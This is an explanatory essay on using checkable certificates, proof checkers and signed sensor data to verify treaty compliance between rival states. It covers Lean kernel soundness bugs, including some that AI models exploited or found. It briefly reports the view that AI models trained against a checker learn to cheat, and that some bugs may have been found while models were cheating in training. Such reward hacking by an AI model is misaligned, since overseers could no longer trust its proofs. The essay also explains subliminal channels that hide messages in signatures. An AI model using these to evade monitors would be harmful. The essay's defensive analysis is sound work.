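# How checkable certificates shift trust to sensors, data provenance and specifications

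## What does a checkable certificate prove, and what does it take for granted?

A checkable certificate is data attached to a claim that lets a simple program, called the checker, confirm that the claim follows from stated inputs. The formal statement that the checker confirms is called the specification. Computer scientists developed certificates to catch bugs in complicated software. Certificates also interest people who design agreements between rival states, because the checker's result doesn't depend on who produced the certificate. A state can therefore check a claim from a rival's computers without trusting those computers.

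In *Criteria for Comparative Evaluations of Treaty Verification Monitoring Systems*, a paper from the US national laboratories, Brotz, Waterworth and colleagues (2017) call the party that tries to prove its compliance with such an agreement the host, and the party that inspects to determine compliance the monitor. Neither can assume that the other is honest, so Brotz and colleagues judge an inspection system from both sides. From the monitor's side, they assume that the host may cheat, and from the host's side, that the monitor may tamper with equipment or try to collect secrets. A certificate suits this setting because it doesn't depend on goodwill. But it proves only that a formal statement holds of certain data, while the monitor wants to know whether a state is keeping an agreement.

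### Certifying algorithms

An ordinary program takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y*, and the user usually cannot tell whether a bug has made *y* wrong. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns *y* together with a certificate, or witness, *w*. The checker reads *x*, *y* and *w* and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct answer for *x*.

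Mehlhorn and Näher, two of the computer scientists behind the idea, came to it through a bug in their own software. They maintained LEDA, a library of algorithms, which in 1991 gained a program that tests whether a graph is planar. (A graph is a set of points, or vertices, joined by lines, or edges; it is planar if it can be drawn with no two edges crossing.) In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classed as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) recounts that they took some days to find the bug. They concluded more generally that a yes or no was too little for such a complex question, and that a program should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check.

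A smaller example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that every vertex can be coloured red or blue so that each edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. If the graph is bipartite, the witness is such a colouring, and the checker goes through the edges once to confirm that the two ends of each edge differ in colour. If it is not, the witness is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of edges. In a loop of five vertices, *a* to *e*, if *a* is red, then *b* must be blue, *c* red, *d* blue and *e* red. But *e* is also joined to *a*, so an edge joins two red vertices. Starting with blue leads to the same contradiction.

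Finding the witness takes more thought. The program colours some vertex red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording which vertex gave each one its colour. If it then finds an edge whose ends have the same colour, it follows the recorded links back from both ends until the two trails meet. Because the ends share a colour, the trails' lengths are both even or both odd. Together the trails therefore have an even number of edges, and adding the edge between their ends makes an odd cycle.

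The user doesn't need to know any of this. To accept a "no", they only need to understand why nobody can two-colour an odd loop. Only the programmer needs the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop, which guarantees that the program will always have a witness to return.

In this example the search is quick too, so the main benefit is that the user has less to understand and trust. For harder problems, the gap between finding an answer and checking it is wider. McConnell and colleagues count 280 lines of code in LEDA's program for finding the largest possible set of pairs in a graph without using any vertex twice, and 26 in its checker. For the planarity test, the figures are 900 and 130. In satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, the finder may have to search through a huge number of combinations, while the checker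 evaluates the formula once with the proposed values. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes this arrangement as "transferring trust from a complex, unverified program to a simple, verified validator".

An accepted certificate covers only one input. A rejection doesn't prove that the output *y* is wrong, because *y* may be right and only the certificate *w* faulty. A monitor who receives a bad certificate therefore has reason to ask for another, but doesn't yet have proof of cheating.

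McConnell and colleagues warn that a program could tamper with its input *x* before answering, a problem that matters more for treaties. A sorted list, for example, is no use if it does not contain the items the user supplied. One remedy is for the checker to keep a private copy of the input that the program cannot reach. A treaty monitor has no such copy, because its input is whatever happened inside the host's plant, and the monitor learns of that only through instruments on the host's territory.

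### Hashes, signatures and formal proofs

Proposals for treaty certificates draw on a few tools from cryptography and logic. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A state can commit to a document without showing it by publishing the document's hash, provided it first mixes in random data so that others cannot guess the contents and test their guesses against the hash. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that message.

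A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker, with high probability, that a statement is true and reveals nothing about why it is true. Some versions are short and need no back-and-forth between prover and checker, so they can serve as certificates.

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from axioms or earlier steps, so a machine can check it. A proof assistant is software that helps people construct such proofs and checks every step. Writing these proofs has been slow. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes a 1,000-line compiler optimisation (a routine that rewrites programs to run faster) whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of an expert's time. AI is now changing how much work this takes. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British government research programme, Ammann proposes leaving the search for proofs and certificates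 to AI agents while keeping the checker small. If the plan works, producing a certificate will take little effort, and a monitor can spend more effort on what the certificate assumes.

### Six premises

An invented treaty illustrates those assumptions. Suppose it allows a plant to process 1,000 units a month. A sensor at the end of the production line counts the units and signs one reading a day. At the end of June the host hands over thirty signed readings, which total 940, and a certificate for the specification "the readings in *d* total no more than 1,000", where *d* is the list of readings. The certificate can simply list the running total after each day. The checker then confirms thirty additions and compares the last total with the limit. If the host regards its daily output as a trade secret, it can instead supply hashes of the readings and a zero-knowledge proof that the signed readings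 behind the hashes meet the same specification. Adding thirty numbers would not normally require a certificate, but the example is simple so that none of the failures below comes from difficult mathematics.

Once the checker accepts the certificate, the monitor knows that data *d* satisfies the specification. To conclude that the host complied in June, the monitor needs six further premises.

1. The checker is sound: it accepts a certificate only if the specification really holds of the data.
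2. The data are authentic: they are exactly what the named sensor produced, unaltered.
3. The reading is accurate: it matches the physical quantity that the sensor is there to measure.
4. The provenance is right: the documented origin and custody of the measured object show that it is the declared one.
5. The data are complete: they leave out nothing relevant to the obligation.
6. The specification matches the obligation: whoever satisfies the formal statement has done what the treaty requires.

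Each premise adds people, devices or documents to the trusted base, which is everything that could make an accepted certificate misleading if it were wrong or corrupt. Any of the six premises can fail without changing what the monitor sees, which is an accepted certificate and a total of 940.

Suppose the checker confirms every addition, but its programmer forgot to make it check that the running total starts at zero. The plant processes 1,090 units, but the host starts the total at −150, so thirty correct additions end at 940. Unlike in the other five cases, the certificate only appears valid, because a sound checker would have rejected it. The mistake is realistic. Alkassar and colleagues found that a published checker for one LEDA program lacked a necessary test.

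Now suppose the checker is sound but the data are forged. The host's engineers have extracted the secret key from the sensor. They subtract five units from each day's reading and sign the altered figures, so 1,090 units again become 940. Every signature passes, because a signature shows only that someone with the key signed the message. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, asks for more than a valid signature. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines "authentication measures" as measures that give assurance that information actually comes from the particular piece of equipment and is genuine. This covers the physical protection of the device as well as the algorithm inside it.

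Authentic data can still be wrong. A sensor that misses one unit in five will record 940 when 1,175 have gone past, and it will sign the false count just as it would a true one. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examines how a host and a monitor who each presume the other deceitful can both trust a stream of monitoring data. It starts from the stated assumption that a data acquisition system exists, and deals only with manipulation of the data, such as forgery, modification and retransmission. It concludes that "a complete technical solution is in hand" for trustworthy treaty verification, but on the paper's own assumptions, that solution covers the data's authenticity and not their accuracy.

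Provenance can fail even when the sensor works perfectly. Suppose the host moves the sensor one night from the treaty plant, which makes 1,300 units in June, to a pilot line in the next building, which makes 940. The readings are genuine and accurate, but they describe the pilot line instead of the treaty plant. Ammann raises the same worry about software, where a party that did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved what is inside, but seals add dependencies of their own. According to the IAEA, inspectors must examine the container and the method of attachment along with the seal before they can conclude that nobody has interfered.

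The sensor may also be in the right place while the plant has a second exit. If 200 units leave through a door without a sensor, the true total is 1,140, and checking the thirty readings will not reveal the missing units. The IAEA faced this problem on a much larger scale when undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states. Better arithmetic on the declared material would not have found those locations. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which led to a new model agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1997.

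The last failure is a specification that doesn't match what the negotiators meant, which can happen even with no defective device and no hidden door. Suppose they meant to limit output over any thirty days, but the specification totals output by calendar month. The plant processes 40 units in the first half of June and 900 in the second, then 900 in the first half of July and 40 in the second. Each month totals 940, so both certificates are valid, but the plant processed 1,800 units in the thirty days from 16 June to 15 July. Drafters can leave a gap like this in good faith. Even in LEDA, with no adversary involved, some specifications rested on assumptions that nobody noticed until someone had to write the checker.

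The host may have complied with the treaty even if a premise is false. For example, a sensor may count some units twice when the host is well under the limit. But the certificate no longer proves compliance, and running the checker again will not reveal the problem, because the checker's inputs are the same whether or not the premise holds. The monitor needs separate evidence for each premise: sensor tests, custody records, site inspections and an agreed reading of the treaty text.

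The boundaries between the premises are debatable. For example, one could describe the sensor on the pilot line as an inaccurate measurement of the treaty plant. Brotz and colleagues had a similar difficulty drawing up criteria that neither overlap nor leave anything out, and they concede that a perfect list may be impossible. Their list is still close to the six premises. Its criteria for the monitor include completeness of coverage, accuracy, tampering and circumvention. The team weighted the criteria in place of the policymakers who would do so in practice, giving completeness a third of the monitor's total, tampering and circumvention about a fifth each, accuracy a twelfth, and the rest to cost and safety. These weights are the judgement of one team trying out a method, but hardly any of the total goes to the step from data to formal statement, which is the step that a certificate secures.

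Arms controllers have long distinguished data from conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* separates monitoring, the gathering of data relevant to an obligation, from verification, which involves a judgement at the political level about whether a party is complying. A UN panel of government experts also defined verification as a process that ends in a judgement, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, repeats that definition. In those terms, a certificate improves the evidence for the judgement, but somebody still has to decide whether the six premises hold.

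### Proofs relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, in the strongest case a proof certificate, that the system satisfies the specification. This guarantee holds only relative to the world model.

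Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic substances, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. If the model omits some toxin, the proof remains correct, but the machine may still approve an order for a sequence that helps to produce it. In the plant treaty, the premises about accuracy, provenance and completeness serve as the world model, because they connect the symbols in the specification to things in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for a kind of completeness, in that the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

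Dalrymple and colleagues defend such models against the objection that the world is too complex for them. They argue that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair defence against rival approaches to AI safety, and it partly applies to treaties. A host and a monitor who have written down their assumptions know what they disagree about, but they still need evidence that the assumptions are true. Ammann similarly argues that as proof search scales up, the trust base "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully.

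Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include doubt about a model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the plant, if the assumptions have at most a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, the certificate supports its conclusion over thirty days with a probability of at least 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, even though the proof contains no error. The calculation needs a value for ε, which engineers can estimate for a sensor that drifts or jams by testing many sensors. This method does not work for a host that may have copied the signing key, because how often that happens depends on what the host wants and what it thinks the monitor will notice.

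## Can both sides trust the program that checks the certificate?

An unsound checker makes every certificate worthless, as the running total that started at −150 showed. But the checker's soundness is the only one of the six premises that a monitor can investigate without the host's help. The monitor can read the checker's code, write its own version and run it at home on its own computers.

### Why proof assistants have a kernel

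Programmers keep checkers small because a short program has less room for bugs, and someone who distrusts it can read all of it. LEDA's 26-line checker is an extreme case. A checker for formal proofs has to be longer, since it must recognise every valid step in a logic rich enough for most of mathematics. Proof assistants therefore use a single component, the kernel, to check every proof.

In Lean, a proof assistant popular with AI companies, people write proofs in a convenient language, often with AI's help. Lean expands what they write into a proof term, which spells out every step, and a separate part of Lean, the kernel, accepts or rejects that term. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a cryptographic certificate. If the kernel is sound, a bug elsewhere in Lean may block a correct proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

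A bug in the kernel can do far more damage. Logicians write False for a statement that can never be true, and every other statement follows from it. A host that got one proof of False through the monitor's kernel could therefore certify any specification, including one about a plant's output. A bug that allows this is called a soundness bug.

Lean's designers wanted a simple kernel partly because soundness bugs kept turning up in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. This worked at first, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history (Carneiro 2024, *Lean4Lean*). For Lean 4, the developers added features to the kernel to make it faster, which introduced some soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel* notes that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too.

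Carneiro lists testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as remedies. He expects least from testing, because soundness bugs are rare and tend to involve errors the developer never thought of.

### A checker for each side

Reimplementing the checker suits rival states well. Lean can export a proof as a text file of definitions and proof terms, with no code to run, and any program that follows Lean's rules can check the file. The host can produce the file however it likes, and each state can then check it with its own program. Each program needs only unilateral trust, meaning that only the state that supplied it must rely on it. A single shared checker would need mutual trust, because both states would rely on it and each would have to make sure that the other had not planted a fault.

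A state clearly has the means to write a checker. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean, listed 36 entries in late November 2026. Some are variants of one another, but the entries are written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The site runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both reject all 97 invalid proofs. Nine other entries accept between one and six of them.

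Two separate checkers may have the same bugs. Carneiro calls his checker, lean4lean, an independent reimplementation. But according to the Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"*, the checker derives directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

Lean also lacks a clear written account of what a checker must do. Breitner (2026) raised this as an open problem in *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion thread about the site, since developers have little to go on except the behaviour of the official kernel. The Arena includes 30 unusual cases that a checker may reasonably accept or reject. Such a case could start a dispute between rival states even if neither checker has a bug. The host's checker could accept a certificate that the monitor's rejects, with each following the rules as its programmers understood them. The states could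 write their own checkers, but they would first have to agree on one written set of rules for the logic.

### AI searches for false proofs

In 2026 people began using AI to attack these programs systematically. In March, Tristan Stérin and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to look for proofs of False. They found seven in Rocq, some in unofficial Lean checkers and none in Lean's official kernel. On 22 July, however, Lean's developers released *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found in the official kernel with help from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

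A more embarrassing case came three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for nearly a century, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the "disproof".

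*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, describes what happened next. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements. The repaired version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), is also dated 28 July.

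The false disproof got past both checkers by exploiting two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel lacked a check on one unusual kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner guesses that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

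De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. This is fair, though it is a lot to expect of users. Attackers can learn from a public repair exactly what is wrong with every copy that hasn't been updated, and in July a week's delay was enough. A treaty would have to allow for this. If a joint commission had to approve each new version of a shared checker, the states might rely for months on a program with a publicly known bug, whereas a state that runs its own checker can patch it the same day.

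Many users would not have been running a second kernel. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's manual, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones meant to mislead. For malicious attempts, Lean's developers recommend a tool named Comparator. It builds the proof inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where hostile code can do no damage, and exports the result. According to the manual, it then runs the kernel again outside the sandbox and checks that the theorem matches the one the user asked for. Comparator did not catch the July bug. It can also run Nanoda, but this is optional, and the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leaves it switched off.

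The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, list fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past Comparator when it ran only the official kernel. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) removed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

These three September bugs help show what a second checker adds. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited one of them. Another was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs run on, so it did not affect checkers built without that runtime. But nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the third, apparently because it had the same flaw as the official kernel. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have this flaw, although it is supposed to be less independent than nanoda. Shared history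 is therefore only a rough guide to which checkers will fail together.

### The software around the kernel

Carneiro's third remedy is formal verification, which means proving that the checker itself follows the rules of the logic. Kumar co-authored one such checker, Candle. Carneiro is working on a proof for lean4lean, and the work exposed a soundness bug in Lean's kernel while it was still far from complete. The largest gap in the theory behind his proof concerns inductive types, which are types defined by listing the ways to build their members. The July bug was in the kernel's handling of these types.

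Even with a complete proof, users would still have to trust other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. The agents had proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, then had a Claude agent look for bugs in the remaining code, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up.

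The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. In about 19 hours it made 105,823,818 runs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow (a write past the end of allocated memory) in the Lean runtime, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the file's headers, and the agent found that a malformed archive could crash it.

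Nineteen hours of fuzzing found faults in the unverified parser and runtime but none in the verified code, which is good evidence that the proofs helped. That does not show the verified code is faultless, and fuzzing mostly detects crashes and memory errors, not wrong answers. A proof checker has similar layers. A parser reads the certificate before the kernel does, and as one participant in the Arena thread observed, a faulty parser could change the meaning of a theorem. The kernel may also depend on a runtime and outside libraries. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce false results in rare cases.

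A proof checker's display can also mislead. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying its usual check marks beside a few lines of nonsense. The fault was in a routine that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel's logic, but a monitor that looked only at the check marks would still have been fooled.

### Two checkers against one determined host

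A second checker is a strong defence against accidents, because an honest proof is unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both programs. But a dishonest host can download both checkers and spend months searching for a false certificate that both accept, while the monitor receives only the successful attempt. Multiplying the two checkers' chances of error would therefore overstate the protection, even if the programs had nothing in common.

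Two practitioners, Max and Thomas, disagree about how well such an attack could hide. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, they have a $256 bet on whether an AI-generated false proof will pass Comparator within a year and survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. Max, who has worked in cybersecurity, thinks one will, because AI models trained against a checker learn to cheat and nobody can guarantee the security of a complicated system. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks people will spot the trick. The exported file cannot run code, so they can safely examine it with as many tools as they like. For example, when someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small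 exploit buried in an enormous proof, since AI can now easily produce 100 million lines.

Thomas's argument is persuasive for mathematics, where a false proof of a famous claim attracts experts at once. A treaty certificate would attract much less interest because it would typically confirm something routine, such as that a plant stayed under its limit in June, and it might be one of hundreds. To get the protection Thomas describes, the monitor would have to examine every certificate as if it were hostile, including the ones it expected to be true.

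The monitor could also keep one of its checkers secret, so that the host couldn't test false certificates against it. But a secret checker would get none of the public scrutiny that exposed the bugs of 2026. Another defence is for the two states to agree on a much simpler logic than Lean's. The plant treaty needs only addition and a comparison, so its checker wouldn't need the features where Lean's bugs appeared. Breitner's "mini" kernel is a step in this direction, since it handles only part of Lean. On the Arena it declines 45 of the 150 valid proofs and 21 of the 97 invalid ones, but it accepts none of the invalid ones.

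The monitor can also keep every certificate and check them all again each time someone repairs a bug. A host that had exploited the bug would have given the monitor lasting evidence of cheating, though the monitor might discover it only after making a concession it could not take back. The evidence would also be more incriminating than an ordinary bad certificate, which may be an honest mistake. According to the notes for *Lean 4.34.0*, all three of the September bugs need a deliberately constructed input. The host might still blame its software. Max points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of the bugs the company reported because someone asked them to look, or whether they came across some of them while cheating in training. A host could likewise claim that the AI that wrote its certificates had found the bug without being asked to look, and the monitor might be unable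 to tell whether this was true.

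## How can one state trust a sensor on another state's soil?

The monitor can run its checker at home, but its sensors have to be on the host's territory. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on this problem in the late 1970s, when governments were negotiating tighter limits on underground nuclear tests. According to Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, they took less than 18 months to deploy the National Seismic Station, an unattended observatory for detecting tests from inside another country. They had already built an unmanned station that could detect tampering. In 1981 and 1982, they set up a trial network to see how the newer equipment held up over time, according to the lab's *Sandia's FACT Site*.

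Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked on making a monitoring station's data believable to everyone who relies on them. Suppose the United States, the monitor, puts a seismometer in the Soviet Union, the host. The monitor fears that the host will replace the record of an explosion with one from a quiet day. The host fears that the monitor's equipment will send out more than data on ground movements. If the monitor announces that it has recorded a nuclear test, other countries will want proof that it didn't make up the record.

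### From a shared key to chained signatures

In the simplest design, the seismometer and the monitor share a secret key. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the station adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit reading and encrypts the resulting 64 bits as one block. The monitor decrypts the block and accepts it only if the zeros are there. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible blocks decrypt to a number ending in 16 zeros, so a host that invents a block without knowing the key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of having it accepted.

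But the host cannot read encrypted data, so it doesn't know what is leaving its territory. The monitor can't give the host the key in advance, because the host could then encrypt false readings. The monitor can instead hand over each key just after using it, but by the time the host decrypts the message, any secret in it has already left.

A shared key also can't convince anyone else that the readings are authentic, because the monitor holds the same key as the seismometer and could have written every message itself. Test-ban inspectors who send readings from tablets in the field face a similar choice today between shared-key codes and signatures. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, find that shared-key codes are faster, but that only a signature prevents an inspector from later denying that they sent a reading.

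With public-key signatures, the host no longer has to wait. The seismometer keeps its secret key in a sealed module, and the host gets the matching public key before the station sends anything. The host can therefore check each message before it leaves but cannot forge one. In *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, Omura describes a version of Simmons's idea in which the module signs each block of seismic data and the station sends it to both countries, and perhaps to the United Nations. However, the monitor supplied the module and may have kept a copy of the secret key, which would let it fabricate evidence of a test.

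Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each party needs to trust only the part it supplied. For example, the monitor's module could sign each reading, and the host's module could then sign the reading together with the monitor's signature. The monitor trusts the result because the host doesn't have the monitor's key, and the host trusts it because the monitor can't add the host's signature to a fabricated reading. An outside arbiter knows that a forgery would require both keys and that two rivals have little reason to collude. If there were only one signing module, both parties would have to trust it.

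The paper also claims that no party can weaken the others' confidence by acting alone. A host incriminated by a reading might try by publishing its secret key and announcing that anyone could have signed the reading. The monitor would still trust the reading because its own module signed it too. An arbiter might suspect the monitor of forging the reading with the published key, but not if the arbiter had supplied a third module to the chain.

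### Messages hidden inside signatures

The host still has reason to worry about the signatures themselves, because the monitor's equipment chooses some of the numbers in them. *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (Schmeh, 2018) recounts an example from a US plan to shuttle 100 Minuteman missiles among 1,000 launch sites so that the Soviet Union could never know which sites to attack. A sealed unit at each site would report "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet-built cryptographic module would authenticate the answer, so the Soviet Union could count the missiles without locating them. Simmons realised that the module could hide the site's location in its answers. The US National Security Agency thought his method would work in theory but be easy to prevent.

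Some of the history is doubtful. One of Schmeh's readers disputes that the SALT II treaty required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX, which wouldn't affect the mathematics. By Simmons's own account, the United States dropped the shuttling plan because of its cost.

In the simplest case, each reading has two valid encrypted forms, and the host's public key decrypts both to the same reading. Whichever form arrives, the host sees the reading it expected. The monitor knows both secret encryption keys, so it can work out which form the station sent. If one form stands for 0 and the other for 1, each message carries a hidden bit. Ten messages can identify one of 1,000 launch sites, because ten bits have 1,024 combinations.

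In this scheme the hidden bit makes forgery easier. Every reading has two valid forms, so 2⁴⁹ of the 2⁶⁴ blocks are acceptable, and a forger's chance of success doubles to 1 in 32,768. Simmons then found that some digital signatures have room to hide a message without making forgery easier. In the ElGamal scheme, every signature depends on a number that the signer is supposed to pick at random, but a dishonest signer can use one that encodes a message.

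As an example with small numbers, suppose the station's secret key is 3 and its public key is 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23. To sign the reading 8, the station picks a number *r* and computes *x*, the remainder when 5ʳ is divided by 23. It then finds a *y* for which 3*x* + *ry* leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 22, and sends *x* and *y* as the signature. If *r* is 7, then *x* is 17 and *y* is 19. The host checks the signature by comparing 5⁸ with 10¹⁷ × 17¹⁹. Both leave a remainder of 16 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid. But a monitor that knows the secret key can solve the equation for *r* and recover the 7, which is the hidden message. The host has no grounds for complaint, because an honest station might have picked 7 by chance. Real signatures use numbers with hundreds of digits, so the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

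The monitor needs the station's secret key to read *r*, and that key would also let it forge readings. This would discourage an honest monitor from using a lone module. In the chained design, however, the monitor can hold its own module's key without reducing anyone's confidence in the data, so it can use the channel.

*The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes a slower method that needs no shared key. The station tries one value of *r* after another until the last few bits of *x* spell out the message. Ten bits take about a thousand tries, so a single signature could reveal a launch site. The paper also describes a faster channel in ElGamal signatures that reveals only part of the secret key. The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US government standard, doesn't have this faster channel. Anderson and colleagues conclude that DSA's design keeps the room for hidden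 messages to a minimum, although some cryptographers had suspected that its designers wanted to make such messages easy. Simmons (1994) examined how to send them in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*.

The host can also interfere with the choice of random numbers. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) gives it the role of an "active warden". The station first commits to a number without revealing it. The host then picks another number at random, and the station has to sign using the product of the two. The host's number makes the product random whatever the station chose, so the station cannot use it to carry a message. The host checks that the station followed the procedure before passing the signature on, and it learns nothing that would let it forge one.

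This answers the host's fear, but the host has to take part in every signature, and Desmedt concedes that his signature scheme is less practical than his scheme for authenticating messages one at a time. A station could also send information through small variations in timing or in the electrical signal, which need a separate remedy. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) designed a "Red Box" for warhead monitoring that signs data from authentic equipment and sends them to the host, which reviews them and forwards them to the monitor. A review of this kind can catch an unwanted reading but not a message hidden in the signature, because the readings themselves look normal.

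### One seismometer, two signatures

Simmons's claim to have "a complete technical solution" is largely fair for the manipulation of data. But he takes for granted the seismometer, its cable, its power supply and the ground around it. Chaining cannot divide trust in these the way it divides trust in signatures, because both modules sign the same number. If someone disconnects the seismometer and plays a recording of a quiet day into the modules, the false reading will get two valid signatures.

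Each state could install its own complete seismometer, so that neither had to rely on an instrument the other had built. The host would still control the site and the power supply. To trust the readings, the monitoring state therefore needs safeguards that cryptography doesn't provide, such as sealed equipment, alarms and visits.

### Keys and alarms in the test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, oversees more than 300 stations around the world that monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures for such a network because many states would have to check the data.

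Too many states are involved for each to attach its own module to every station. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos proposed sharing management of the keys instead. Several parties would have to agree that a public key belonged to a given station. Draelos also noted that the states had not yet agreed on which threats the network should withstand or whom to trust.

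Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how one organisation built a system like this from 1999. They don't name the organisation, but its worldwide sensors, mutually distrusting member governments and signature standard all match the CTBTO's. Its stations sign data at the time of observation, as close to the sensor as possible. For continuous data, the station signs each transmission frame separately, and the frames contain information that exposes old data replayed as new.

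When a station gets a new key, a team on site generates a key pair and sends the public half to a key management centre in messages that the team members sign. Officials at the centre check those signatures, and a minimum number of officials must approve the key, so no one person can complete the procedure. The centre then issues a signed statement that the key belongs to the station. Engineers call this statement a digital certificate, which is different from a checkable certificate.

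The designers had considered splitting the power to sign mathematically among several parties, so that nobody held a complete key. But several governments insisted on DSA, for which no practical way of doing this existed at the time. The governments were worried about export controls on encryption, and DSA keys can only sign data, while RSA keys can also encrypt it. The organisation therefore settled for dividing trust administratively.

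The private key stays at the station. The *CD1.1 User Manual* from Güralp Systems, a British maker of seismic instruments, describes a hardware device in the company's equipment that generates the key pair and holds the private key. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* lists an April 2026 course that teaches the people who look after station keys to generate key pairs and install the centre's signed statements. The station stands on the host's territory and is often run by the host's own staff, so the secrecy of the key depends on the hardware and on tamper alarms.

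Crawford and Chadwick describe alarms that add a warning to the station's data when someone opens protected equipment. Routine maintenance triggers the same warning, so staff compare each one with a published schedule. Someone could avoid the warning by cutting the station's connection, but staff at the data centre would notice the missing data. A host state could still use a scheduled repair as cover for tampering, which is one reason to have representatives of other states present during work on critical equipment.

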